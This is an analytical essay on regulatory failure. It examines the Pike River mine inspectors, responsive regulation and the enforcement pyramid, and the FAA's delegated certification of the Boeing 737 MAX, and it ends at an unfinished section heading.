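A mine needs a second way out in case a fire or a rockfall blocks the first. In the mid-1990s the company planned two tunnels. By 2000 it had replaced one of them in its plans with a vertical ventilation shaft and an electric hoist, and by 2005 it had replaced the hoist with a ladder. The ladder was supposed to be used only until the company built an exit that people could walk through. In May 2008 Louw told the inspectors that the ladder would be in use for about seven months.

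In February 2009 the bottom 30 metres of the shaft collapsed. Poynter went down it in a construction hoist to see the damage, and the company then spent several months building a bypass. From mid-2009 the shaft was the official second exit. Workers using it had to climb 110 metres, which the Commission judged exhausting in normal conditions and probably impossible in an emergency.

Poynter inspected the mine in October 2009 and January 2010 without considering the exit. He raised it on 8 April 2010, and learned that the workers had been asking about it too. He looked up the shaft and concluded that it counted as an exit because someone could technically climb it, but that it was not a suitable escape route. He asked the company for a plan and a timetable for an escape route that people could walk through. He also considered issuing a notice, but feared that Pike would challenge it in court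 and win because a person could climb out.

Four days later the company sent Poynter the record of a safety meeting it had held in March. Those present had agreed that the shaft should not count as a second exit without another full risk assessment. The record would have helped him in court, because it showed that they had doubted the argument he expected the company to make. It did not mention building a new exit.

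In August he raised the matter again, noting that the ladder "meets the minimum requirement" but that he and the mine's manager agreed the mine needed another exit. On 31 August he wrote that the company needed the exit "as soon as possible", because it was about to start extracting coal with more people underground, and again asked for a plan and a timetable. He set no deadline, and hydro mining began in September.

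Poynter received the plan at his next inspection, on 2 November. The new exit needed 1,400 metres of tunnel and more than 50 weeks of work. When he read the plan later, he realised that the company meant to start full hydro mining before the exit was finished. He thought this was unsatisfactory and decided to raise it with the company, but the mine exploded 17 days after his visit.

At the hearing, lawyers asked Poynter why he had not issued a prohibition notice. He said that the regulation was hard to interpret, that someone more senior would have had to decide, and that he believed Pike's managers were treating the exit as a priority. The Commission did not accept this. It considered a prohibition notice the only appropriate response once the company turned to hydro mining, by which time Poynter had already asked for the same plan twice.

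### A crushed foot and 41 pages

In the early morning of 14 February 2010, a machine that bolts the mine's roof crushed a miner's foot. Poynter was at the mine five hours later and investigated in detail. He found that a supervisor had seen a similar dangerous act earlier in the shift and had done nothing to prevent a repeat. The company had left a faulty bolting rig in service, and an apprentice was operating it without authorisation.

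Poynter concluded that the company might have broken the law, but he recommended against prosecution. He reasoned that the miner had suffered enough and that the company had dismissed the supervisor and taken corrective action. His manager agreed.

When Poynter closed the file in September, he noted that someone had disabled a safety device on the machine's other bolting rig by tying down its lever with a cable tie. The tampering had played no part in the accident and nobody investigated it, though Poynter spoke to the mine's manager several times about warning the workforce. The Commission found it "difficult to fathom" why the company did not receive even a written warning.

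Three weeks before that accident, on 22 January, Poynter noticed the mine's accident register on a screen and asked for the last three months of entries. The company emailed him 41 pages the same day, but he did not review them, because of time and other work pressures.

At the hearing, lawyers took Poynter through the mine's records. He had not known that workers were bypassing methane sensors, or how often people had found cigarette lighters and other banned items underground. He also had not known that a sensor at the top of the ventilation shaft had repeatedly shown methane at 1.25% or more in the weeks before the explosion. Air from the whole mine mixes on its way up the shaft, so such a reading meant a much higher concentration somewhere below. The Commission observed that he was plainly disturbed. He said that he would have investigated the bypassing if he had known about it, and that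 the company should have reported each gas spike to the department.

Poynter could not have learned of those spikes from the 41 pages, which dated from the end of 2009. But an inspectorate that regularly collected and read such records would have had a good chance of seeing the spikes in October 2010. Poynter said that the department had no system for obtaining and analysing mine records and had not trained inspectors in auditing. Inspectors mostly walked round the mine and looked, which was not enough. Poynter last inspected the mine during the 48 days in which workers were reporting explosive levels of gas.

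### Two inspectors and 2,969 agreements

Firmin and Poynter were responsible for about 1,000 workplaces across New Zealand. In early 2010 these included 925 quarries, many of which nobody inspected, and eight underground coal mines, which had priority. The mining inspectorate had employed 20 to 25 people in the mid-1990s, when it belonged to another ministry. In the year to June 1997 it made 157 inspections of 18 underground coal mines, about 8.7 per mine. By the late 2000s the Department of Labour had settled on four inspections per mine a year, with extra visits after incidents. Each inspection lasted between four and eight hours, which was too short for an inspector to see all of a large mine, and the company always knew the inspector was coming.

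The department's records also show how rarely inspectors used their stronger powers at the country's coal mines. The periods differ slightly:

| Action | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated agreements | 2005/06 to 2009/10 | 2,969 |
| Infringement notices | 2004/05 to 2009/10 | 57 |
| Improvement notices | January 2005 to June 2011 | 123 |
| Prohibition notices | January 2005 to June 2011 | 11 |

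There were roughly 15 agreements for every workplace assessment that the department recorded at coal mines over about the same years, so many of them must have dealt with small faults that a manager was happy to fix. Their large number is not bad in itself, but the drop in improvement notices after the department introduced negotiated agreements in 2005 is more worrying. Inspectors issued 73 notices that year and only five in 2006, and the number never rose above 16 again. This suggests that agreements largely replaced notices, when they should have come before them. Five of the 11 prohibition notices date from the first half of 2011, after the explosion, so inspectors had issued at most six in the nearly six years before it.

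The inspectors' superiors knew that two people were too few. In July 2009 Poynter told the department's Mining Steering Group, which brought together inspectors and their managers, about a warning from Tasmania's chief inspector. Before an accident at the state's Beaconsfield mine, the chief inspector had written to his minister that he lacked the resources to provide an adequate inspection service.

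In February 2010 the group warned senior managers in a memorandum that the potential for a catastrophe was "very real" and that the department had "no realistic means" of covering all the dangerous sites. The managers refused to employ a third inspector. A member of the group had predicted that the decision would be difficult, because no money was available and the post might come at the expense of other staff. A mine inspector then earned at most about NZ$76,000 a year. In July 2011, eight months after the explosion, the department had still not appointed a third inspector.

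### Customers, reputation and productivity

Some of the department's own documents describe its work in the language of client service. Its annual report for 2010–11, the year of the explosion, recorded that it had "delivered" healthier and safer workplaces. The Commission listed measures on which the department based this claim:

- the percentage of customers who were satisfied with the overall quality of service;
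- the percentage of investigations that it completed within five months;
- the percentage of workplaces that had put right the problems it identified after six months;
- the percentage of online enquiries that it answered within three working days;
- the percentage of its workplace assessments that were in the industries its strategy had singled out.

Only the third of these has much to do with whether employers obeyed the law, and an inspector who asked little of them would score well on it. The list has no definition of "customers", who may have included workers seeking advice as well as employers. Either way, no one could have learned from these figures that two inspectors were failing to keep up with the country's mines.

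Poynter said that no manager with a technical background had ever reviewed his work, but that managers at the department had occasionally praised him for following "the modern regulator view" and working with voluntary compliance. He would have had little reason to expect them to welcome a prohibition notice.

In March 2010 the department added the shortage of mine inspectors to its register of risks. The entry listed "service failure" and ended with "Reputational risk in an event." The Commission called this understandable but said it overlooked the real issue, the safety of mine workers. The February memorandum to managers had likewise described political, reputational and service risks to the department. The inspectors' group may have chosen those words to persuade senior managers, in which case they are better evidence of the managers' priorities than of the inspectors' own.

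The department's main strategy papers for 2010 to 2014 focused mainly on improving economic performance rather than on health and safety. Its senior adviser on mining had the job of helping mines to be both "safe and productive". Safety and productivity need not conflict, but they did at Pike River, where building a second exit would have delayed production.

A different ministry, Economic Development, had granted Pike its mining permit and was more openly a facilitator. RNZ reported that the ministry's policy was to process applications as fast as possible, and that it explicitly excluded health and safety from consideration. Two independent investigators later found that its officials had assessed and monitored the permit in a "light-handed and perfunctory way". The officials could have questioned how well the company knew the area's geology, according to Mining Weekly's *Pike River report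 assigns no blame*, but the rules required little information and they aimed to be quick and efficient.

### Was client service the cause?

The Commission instead attributed the regulator's failure to the department's lack of "the focus, capacity or strategies" to make sure that Pike obeyed the law. The department administered 23 acts, on subjects from immigration to accident compensation. Almost nobody on its two relevant leadership teams had expertise in health and safety, and the inspectors' immediate managers knew nothing about mining. In 2010 the Mining Steering Group questioned why the department needed to store copies of mine plans. The department also wrongly treated the employer's primary responsibility for safety as a reason to do less itself.

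The Commission did not conclude that the department's inspectors treated the mine as a client, so calling Pike River a failure of client service is an inference from its evidence. The closest support in the documents it cites is the measure of customer satisfaction and the title of a 2006 internal review, *Review of Coverage of Clients by the Extractives Inspectorate*. Some of the Commission's evidence has a simpler explanation. Overwork explains the 41 unread pages, and a lack of expert support largely explains the fan.

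Overwork is a much weaker explanation for the missing exit. Poynter found time to inspect the shaft, discuss it with the mine's manager and write to the company. He had correctly identified the danger and had the power to issue a notice, though that would have taken more work than another letter, especially if Pike had gone to court. He didn't issue one because he doubted his legal position, expected to need approval from above, and trusted the company. A department that encouraged its staff to use notices could have helped with the first two problems by giving him a lawyer and the authority to decide.

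The way the inspectors spent their scarce time also fits the view that they treated the company as a client. The Commission found that they responded well when the company asked for technical advice or approvals, and Poynter handled many such requests. They had much less contact with the workers. The department did not give workers the inspectors' contact details, and Firmin told the Commission that he could not recall an underground coal miner ever phoning about safety. The miners at Pike River were worried about the exit, but the inspector heard about their concern from the company's side during a visit.

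There is less support for the idea that Pike captured its inspectors. Louw's evasive replies may have been meant to keep Poynter away, but the preference for agreements was the department's policy for all mines. Pike's influence can't explain why the department's inspectors were just as patient with a gold mine that had operated illegally for years with only one way out. Earlier inspectors had visited that mine without acting. Poynter raised the problem in March 2010, and by August the department had issued an improvement notice, which the owner disputed. By September Firmin was working on a negotiated agreement instead.

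Neil Gunningham and David Neal, outside reviewers hired by the department, thought the inspectors' approach at Pike River was appropriate, but the Commission found that the evidence did not support this view. The government accepted that its oversight had failed. The NZ Herald reported that the prime minister, John Key, apologised to the families for the part a "lack of regulatory effectiveness" had played in the disaster. The labour minister gave up the labour portfolio.

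The independent investigators called the Department of Labour's performance as a safety regulator "dysfunctional and ineffectual". They blamed systemic failures and found no carelessness or breach of policy that would justify investigating individual staff, according to *Pike River Independent investigation report released* (2013), a statement by MBIE, the ministry that had absorbed the department. The investigators also wrote that a safety regulator must concentrate on reducing harm instead of on "reputational and organisational risk".

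### What a notice in September 2010 could have changed

The Commission thought an effective regulator would probably have issued a prohibition notice in September 2010, when Pike began hydro mining without a usable second exit. The company would then have had to stop hydro mining until it built one. The new exit was also going to bring in a second supply of fresh air, and the delay would have given the company a chance to improve its ventilation and methane control.

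The men died at once or soon after the explosion, so a better exit alone might not have saved them. The notice would have mattered mainly because it would have stopped the hydro mining. The Commission estimated that the cavity left by hydro mining held about 5,000 cubic metres of methane, and that the explosion burned up to 2,000. A roof fall in the cavity could have pushed out enough gas to fuel the explosion. But gas may also have collected under the roof in the western part of the mine, and halting hydro mining would not have removed that gas. The Commission was therefore more cautious about what the notice would have prevented than about whether the department should have issued it.

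The notice would also have been very expensive for Pike. The company estimated that the new exit would take more than 50 weeks, so it would have lost its main hope of income for about a year while it was borrowing to stay open. It would have had good reason to challenge the notice in court and argue, as Poynter feared it would, that a miner could always climb the ladder.

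## Responsive regulation: when cooperation works and when it fails

The Department of Labour's preference for agreements was supported by a respectable theory, responsive regulation. Under this theory, an inspector begins with persuasion and moves to heavier sanctions if the firm does not cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) set out the standard version in *Responsive Regulation*. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the theory as arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years.

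### Why start with persuasion

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that fear is not the only reason firms obey the law. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had interviewed managers and watched inspectors in coal mining, drug manufacturing and nursing homes. Even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, nursing home managers often agreed to expensive changes "because it is the law", or because the inspector had convinced them that the residents would benefit. An inspector who treats such managers as crooks insults them, and they may stop trying.

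Punishment also uses a lot of a regulator's resources. A mine inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. The firms it oversees will learn to look for loopholes, which the government then has to close with ever more detailed rules.

Friendly inspectors also find out more. Braithwaite saw many cases where a coal mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse took the inspector aside and said head office had refused to pay for some safety measure. The manager then showed the inspector the problem and the files that proved it, hoping the inspector would insist on a repair. A cooperative regulator can therefore collect the evidence it needs to be strict, but this doesn't help if the inspector never insists on repairs.

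Persuasion alone doesn't work on every firm. Ayres and Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5% was credible. This was one official's judgement rather than a measurement, but if he was roughly right, a regulator might need to punish a few firms to stay on good terms with the rest.

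### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is a ladder of sanctions, which they draw as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. This is their example, applied to the solvent warehouse with the broken vapour alarm:

| Rung, from the bottom | At the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | The inspector explains the danger and agrees a repair date with the manager |
| Warning letter | The date passes, and she writes that a penalty will follow |
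| Civil penalty | The firm has to pay money, without a criminal trial |
| Criminal prosecution | The ministry takes the firm to court |
| Temporary closure | The ministry shuts the warehouse or suspends its licence |
| Permanent loss of licence | The firm has to leave the business |

The inspector climbs when the firm refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it complies. Other industries may need different rungs.

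A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If firms abuse that freedom, it makes each firm write its own safety rules, which the government approves and enforces. After that it imposes rules of its own, and as a last resort it makes the penalties automatic.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the lower rungs depend on the higher ones. A firm that cares only about money complies when

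C < p × S

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of detection and S is the sanction. Suppose that repairing the alarm costs $20,000, the inspector has a 10% chance of noticing the fault this year, and the fine is $100,000. The expected fine is $10,000, so the firm leaves the alarm off. If the ministry tripled either the chance of detection or the fine, the expected fine would be $30,000 and the firm would make the repair.

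If the inspector responds to a first offence with a polite request, however, S is zero on her first visit, and a firm of this kind will wait until she asks. The request works only because of what she may do when she returns on the agreed Friday. Suppose a week's closure would cost the firm $50,000 and the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that she would order it. If she is certain to return, p is 1 and the expected loss is $30,000, so he repairs the alarm and she doesn't have to close the firm. If he thinks there is only a one in three chance that she will return, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and he ignores the request.

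One enormous sanction is a poor substitute for several moderate ones. Permanent closure might cost the warehouse $5 million, but if the manager thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a minister would allow it over a single alarm, the expected loss is only $5,000. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with juries that refuse to convict when they think the mandatory sentence is too harsh.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that regulators with more severe sanctions in reserve will need to use them less. A survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had huge powers and almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", though they concede that the survey could not show whether such agencies were more effective. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator never carries out its threats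 because they work or because it has given up.

### Scholz's repeated game

An inspector and a firm usually meet many times, so each has reason to think about how the other will react. In 1984 John Scholz modelled this as a repeated game, which Ayres and Braithwaite adopted. In Scholz's example, a factory emits sulphur. It can comply with the spirit of the pollution rules or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule to the letter. Each box gives the factory's yearly cost and the sulphur removed from the air:

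| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Factory evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

If they play only once, the factory saves $1 million by evading and the regulator gets another 25 tons removed by being strict, whatever the other does. So the factory evades, the regulator is strict, and the factory spends $3 million to remove 75 tons. Both would have preferred the factory to spend $2 million and remove 100 tons.

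Repetition can rescue them if the regulator plays "tit for tat", which means that it starts out flexible and then copies the factory's last move. Suppose the factory evades for one year and then goes back to complying. It saves $1 million in the first year. In the second year it faces a strict regulator and pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Let w be the value today of a dollar next year, including the chance that there will be no next year. Evading pays only if

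$1 million > w × $2 million

that is, if w is below one half. A firm that expects to be in business for decades should therefore cooperate. A firm that may run out of money next year has much less reason to, and Pike River Coal was borrowing to stay open.

This calculation assumes that the regulator always notices evasion. If it instead detects evasion with probability q, and w is 0.9, evading this year costs the factory an expected q × $1.8 million next year. Evading is therefore profitable unless q is above about 56%. If the regulator notices but does nothing, the factory's most profitable choice is to evade every year, however often it is caught.

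At Pike River, the inspectors' agreements with the company had no deadlines, so the company was never clearly in breach. An inspector who has asked for a new exit "as soon as possible" will struggle to say when to stop waiting. Mine records also went unread, which made violations less likely to be detected.

Tit for tat also requires the regulator to keep track of how each company has behaved. The department's database could summarise a company's compliance history, but the summary left out negotiated agreements, even broken ones, according to *Proposals for reform* by the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy. The inspectors at Pike River used only negotiated agreements, so a colleague who looked up the company would have learned very little about whether it kept them.

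### A third party at the table

Repeated contact between inspectors and firms makes both cooperation and capture easier. The Australian survey found that regulators prosecuted less when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that this might reflect either healthy cooperation or capture. New Zealand's eight underground coal mines and their two inspectors, both from the mining industry, fit the pattern closely. Rotating inspectors would reduce the risk of capture but also break up the relationships that make cooperation possible.

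Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose "tripartism", in which a union or public interest group watches both the firm and the regulator. This group should see everything the regulator sees, have a seat at the negotiations, and be able to take the firm to court if the regulator will not. In a unionised workplace, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite goes further and argues that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

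A firm could also win over the union. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the union's members and rival groups should have access to the same information, so that they can replace a representative the firm has won over. They accept that tripartism will fail where the weaker side has no organisation or expertise, and want governments to help pay for technical advice.

New Zealand's coal mines once had something similar. Under a 1979 law, "workmen inspectors" checked mines on the workers' behalf, and could accompany the government's inspector and write their own report to the mine's manager. During a policy review between 2006 and 2009, unions and workers asked for such check inspectors, but employers opposed them. By then, workers' representatives rarely raised anything with the mine inspectors. Firmin had received only one formal hazard notice from a representative, and it concerned an open-cast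 mine.

The miners at Pike River had asked about the second exit. With the rights Ayres and Braithwaite propose, the miners' representative could have read Poynter's letters, noticed that the company had not produced a plan, and gone to court when the department did not act. Worker participation was one of five areas that New Zealand changed after the disaster, according to MBIE's *Responding to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy*.

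### Did Pike River follow the theory?

The department commissioned an outside review of its dealings with Pike River from Neil Gunningham, a lawyer and social scientist at the Australian National University, and David Neal, a barrister who specialised in health and safety law. The review appeared in July 2011. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, lists a 1998 book that Gunningham co-wrote among the critiques of responsive regulation.

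Gunningham and Neal found it "striking" that the inspectors had used only negotiated agreements. They recognised that this might suggest capture, but decided that the inspectors had never needed to be tougher. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy's *What happened at Pike River* quotes their conclusions and rejects most of them:

| Matter | Gunningham and Neal | Royal Commission |
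|---|---|---|
| The company's attitude | It never resisted | It resisted, whatever intentions it expressed |
| The methane ignitions of 2008 | It volunteered detailed information, which Poynter checked for completeness | It sent some information only when pressed, and its last reply was close to truculent |
| The miner's crushed foot in 2010 | The inspector's response was "entirely consistent" with responsive regulation | The company should have faced prosecution, or at least a written warning |
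| The inspectors' workload | Reasonable for a small industry with its accident record | Formidable |

On the ignitions, both sides relied largely on the same email exchange. Gunningham and Neal were right that Poynter checked what the company told him, but the check suggested that the company had reported only a fraction of the ignitions. A responsive regulator would then have trusted the company less and considered a heavier sanction.

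Their view of the crushed foot is easier to defend, because forgiveness is part of the theory and the company had taken corrective action. A lenient response would have been a reasonable start if this had been Pike's first lapse. But the injury came a year after the ignitions, and the inspector had also found a disabled safety device on the same machine. Taken together, the decisions show that the inspector treated every offence as the company's first, even though each decision can look sensible on its own.

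The main disagreement is about what counts as resistance. Pike agreed that it needed a second exit, but it supplied a plan only after repeated requests and started hydro mining in the meantime. Gunningham and Neal considered it cooperative. In Scholz's game, however, only actions count, so a company that promises to act and then does not has stopped cooperating. The Royal Commission's reading is closer to the theory than Gunningham and Neal's was.

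### Capture, too few inspectors or half a doctrine

Gunningham and Neal dismissed regulatory capture as an explanation because they thought Pike had never resisted. The Commission's findings undermine that reason, but they don't show that Pike caused the inspectors' leniency. The department was lenient with other mines too.

A shortage of staff explains more. In 2008–09 New Zealand spent about A$19 per employee on regulating workplace health and safety, against an average of A$30 across the Australian states. Without audits, the inspectors had too little information to judge whether Pike obeyed the law, yet they assumed it was a "best practice" company. This fits the idea that the doctrine was sound but was applied without information, since inspectors cannot respond to cheating they don't know about.

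But Poynter did know about the exit. He lacked a credible way to move up the enforcement pyramid. He expected to need his superiors' approval for a prohibition notice and feared losing in court, and the department's stated aim was to use the minimum intervention. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that firms driven by profit will exploit a strategy based entirely on persuasion. The best explanation is that the department used only the lower levels of the pyramid, and that shortages of staff and information made it harder to see that this was failing.

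Defenders of the theory could easily make this excuse too often. If they blame every failure on a regulator that did not move up the enforcement pyramid, no disaster can count against the theory. Strong evidence against it would be a regulator that set deadlines, checked them, used its stronger powers and still failed in the same way. Even without such a case, the theory is open to the practical objection that it gives officials a good reason not to go beyond persuasion. It tells them to start there, and persuasion is pleasant and takes little effort, while a prohibition notice means a fight with the firm and perhaps with their own superiors.

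### Rare catastrophes and other objections

Responsive regulation is least suited to preventing rare disasters. Braithwaite recommends presuming in favour of milder strategies "until they fail". This is reasonable for late tax returns, but in a coal mine the first failure that anyone notices may kill 29 people. Tit for tat also relies on punishing the firm in the next round, and there may be no next round after an explosion.

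The department's strategy chose which industries to focus on mainly by their personal injuries. It left out mining, which had the third-highest injury rate, apparently because the industry employed fewer than 100,000 people. The Royal Commission saw no sign that catastrophic risk had featured in the department's strategic thinking until recently. This also weakens Gunningham and Neal's view that staffing was reasonable, which rested partly on the industry's "statistical profile".

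A defender can reply that the presumption allows exceptions. Braithwaite considers flexibility and listening more fundamental than the pyramid itself, and the department's policy allowed an immediate notice to prevent serious harm. "Failure" can also mean a missed deadline or a bad gas reading, which a regulator can notice long before an explosion. Stopping dangerous work doesn't have to be a punishment, either. The warehouse inspector can empty the building until the alarm works, without accusing anyone, and still help the manager choose a better sensor. This reply is good where experts know which warning signs matter, as they do with methane, but much weaker for a new technology whose warning signs nobody has worked out yet.

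Ayres and Braithwaite themselves identify other cases in which persuasion fails. A firm that will deal with the regulator only once has no future cooperation to lose. A few owners would rather go out of business than obey, so fines do not make them comply and the regulator has to be able to take away their licence.

The top of the pyramid is also expensive. Braithwaite accepts that the theory requires a "big stick", which poor countries may struggle to afford. He proposes that a weak regulator draw on a network of other organisations as it escalates. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) also concedes that the theory's claims can be false where the final sanction is violence. *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) responds to several drawbacks of the pyramid by proposing a "regulatory diamond", which gives rewards a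 place beside punishment and persuasion.

Braithwaite cites studies as evidence that responsive regulation works. Many concern tax, and others concern corporate crime or companies' disclosures to investors. Offences in these fields happen often enough to be counted, so the studies are weak evidence about rare disasters.

Research on high-hazard industries is more cautious. In the opening chapter of Le Coze and Journé's collection *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), Le Coze explains that governments moved away from detailed rules partly because the rules could not keep up with technology. He then asks why the flexible methods that replaced them also failed to prevent disasters such as the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion.

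Le Coze's example is the regulation of hazardous industrial plants in France. Each company writes a "safety case", a document that explains how it controls its risks, and government inspectors examine it. Local committees bring the companies together with people who live nearby, which gives the public a voice, as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. The inspectors can also demand that another expert review the safety case. But the company chooses and hires that expert, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party that the firm had not picked.

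## Boeing, Grenfell and Deepwater Horizon: other overseers that served the firms they checked

American aircraft manufacturers have even more influence over their own safety checks than French industrial plants do, because the manufacturers' employees carry out most of the checks on a new design. In English construction, developers could choose their inspector, and manufacturers paid for the certificates they used to sell their products. From 1982 to 2010, the agency that regulated American offshore drilling also collected the government's share of the oil revenue. After a disaster in each case, investigators obtained internal documents and questioned the people involved. Their findings show both what the overseers knew and what they did.

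### Boeing's employees as the regulator's deputies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new American airliner before airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check everything, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know more about the aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has relied on delegated certification, in which the firm's own staff, or a body the firm pays, carry out checks for the regulator. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

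About 1,500 Boeing employees worked as "authorized representatives". Boeing paid and supervised them, but they acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. If each representative had sent the office one decision a week, the engineers would have had less than 40 minutes for each one, even if they had done nothing else.

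The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, it authorised the company instead, and the company chose the representatives. Boeing's managers and advisers then acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, so the agency had far fewer enquiries to handle. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but said this check "is no longer there".

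The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs to manufacturers and review new and dangerous ones itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. It at first kept the review of safety documents for a new piece of flight-control software, but later delegated that too.

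### What the FAA did not learn about the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing 157.

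The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four matters that Boeing's representatives knew about but, as far as it could establish, did not report to the FAA:

| Period | What representatives knew | What they or Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing staff wanted to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
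| 2015–2018 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, and had found the result "catastrophic" | Several representatives knew, and none told the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled to counter it | A representative raised the concern; Boeing found no breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | A warning that should have told pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing went on delivering them, and a representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

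The 10-second result mattered because federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. But no rule specifically required Boeing or its representatives to report it, so a representative could follow the FAA's rules without telling the agency the most important fact about the software.

The representatives were often good at spotting problems. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which became the central question in both crashes. Colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Delegation let the FAA use Boeing's expertise only when Boeing's managers agreed there was a problem.

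The FAA also failed to share information between its own offices, which more independent representatives would not have prevented. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the group agreed without knowing about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew about it because they took part in tests it affected, but they did not tell their colleagues.

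### Boeing's survey of its representatives

In November 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure". Of the more than 520 who answered, 39%, or about 200 people, said they had experienced it, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. Among all respondents, 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

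In the same survey, however, some 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, and 90% felt comfortable raising it with their managers. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, cited the 97% figure when committee members asked him about the 39%.

Only about a third of the representatives answered, and those who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond, or more afraid to. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as pressure, and some mentioned heavy workloads and tight schedules. The survey therefore can't show how many representatives approved something they thought unsafe. But delegation depends on the representatives' independence, and Boeing had learned two years before the first crash that many of them felt theirs was under threat.

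### Airlines as customers

Critics had accused the FAA of treating the firms it regulated as customers long before the MAX. In March 2007, FAA inspector Bobby Boutris noticed that a Southwest Airlines plane with a cracked fuselage was overdue for inspection and still flying. Southwest had already reported the problem to his supervisor, who had not grounded the plane (AviationPros, *FAA Blasted on Safety*, 2008). The FAA later calculated that Southwest had flown 46 aircraft on almost 60,000 flights without the required checks for cracks, and on another 1,451 flights after discovering its mistake.

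Boutris and other inspectors testified to the House transportation committee on 3 April 2008 that supervisors had ignored violations because of a "cozy" relationship with the airline, according to PBS's *FAA inspectors claim agency was lax on safety enforcement*. They also criticised the FAA's Customer Service Initiative, which they said encouraged them to see airlines as their customers (The Washington Times, 2008). One of them, Douglas Peters, said the customer was "the person sitting in the seat."

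Three House members, including the committee's chairman, James Oberstar, later accused FAA officials of giving misleading testimony about the initiative. The dispute was over whether the agency had ordered its staff to present it at special meetings with every airline and repair station, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *FAA under fire for 'misleading' maintenance testimony* (2008). Oberstar then proposed a law that would have made the FAA stop calling the firms it regulated "customers" and reserve the word for passengers, according to POGO's *Oberstar Pushes Stronger FAA Whistleblower Office*.

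The FAA's head of safety, Nicholas Sabatini, called the Southwest case an aberration. According to Defense Daily's *Public airing of Southwest maintenance lapses*, the agency had announced the day before the hearing that an audit of American airlines had found 99% compliance. But by then several big airlines had grounded planes and cancelled flights after the lapses came to light. The effect of customer language also cannot be isolated in this case. Peters mentioned a rumour that Southwest had offered jobs to some inspectors, which would give them a financial motive, and the supervisor may have liked the people he dealt with.

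The Daily Herald reported that Sabatini promised to correct the idea that airlines were customers. Twelve years later, an FAA contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff and found that many thought their leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff took part, so unhappy employees may be over-represented.

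However, two decisions that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined support the unhappy employees. On the MAX, fragments from a broken engine could cut the rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected to the design, but the agency's managers approved it. On the 787, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wings' fuel tanks from lightning. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, but Boeing appealed and FAA managers reversed the decision on 1 March.

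FAA managers have the right to overrule the agency's engineers, who may ask for more than the rules require. But the committee found no persuasive answer to the engineers' objections about the rudder cable. Boeing's representatives took no part in overruling the engineers, so the FAA deferred to Boeing even in a decision it had not delegated to the company.

### Was the FAA captured?

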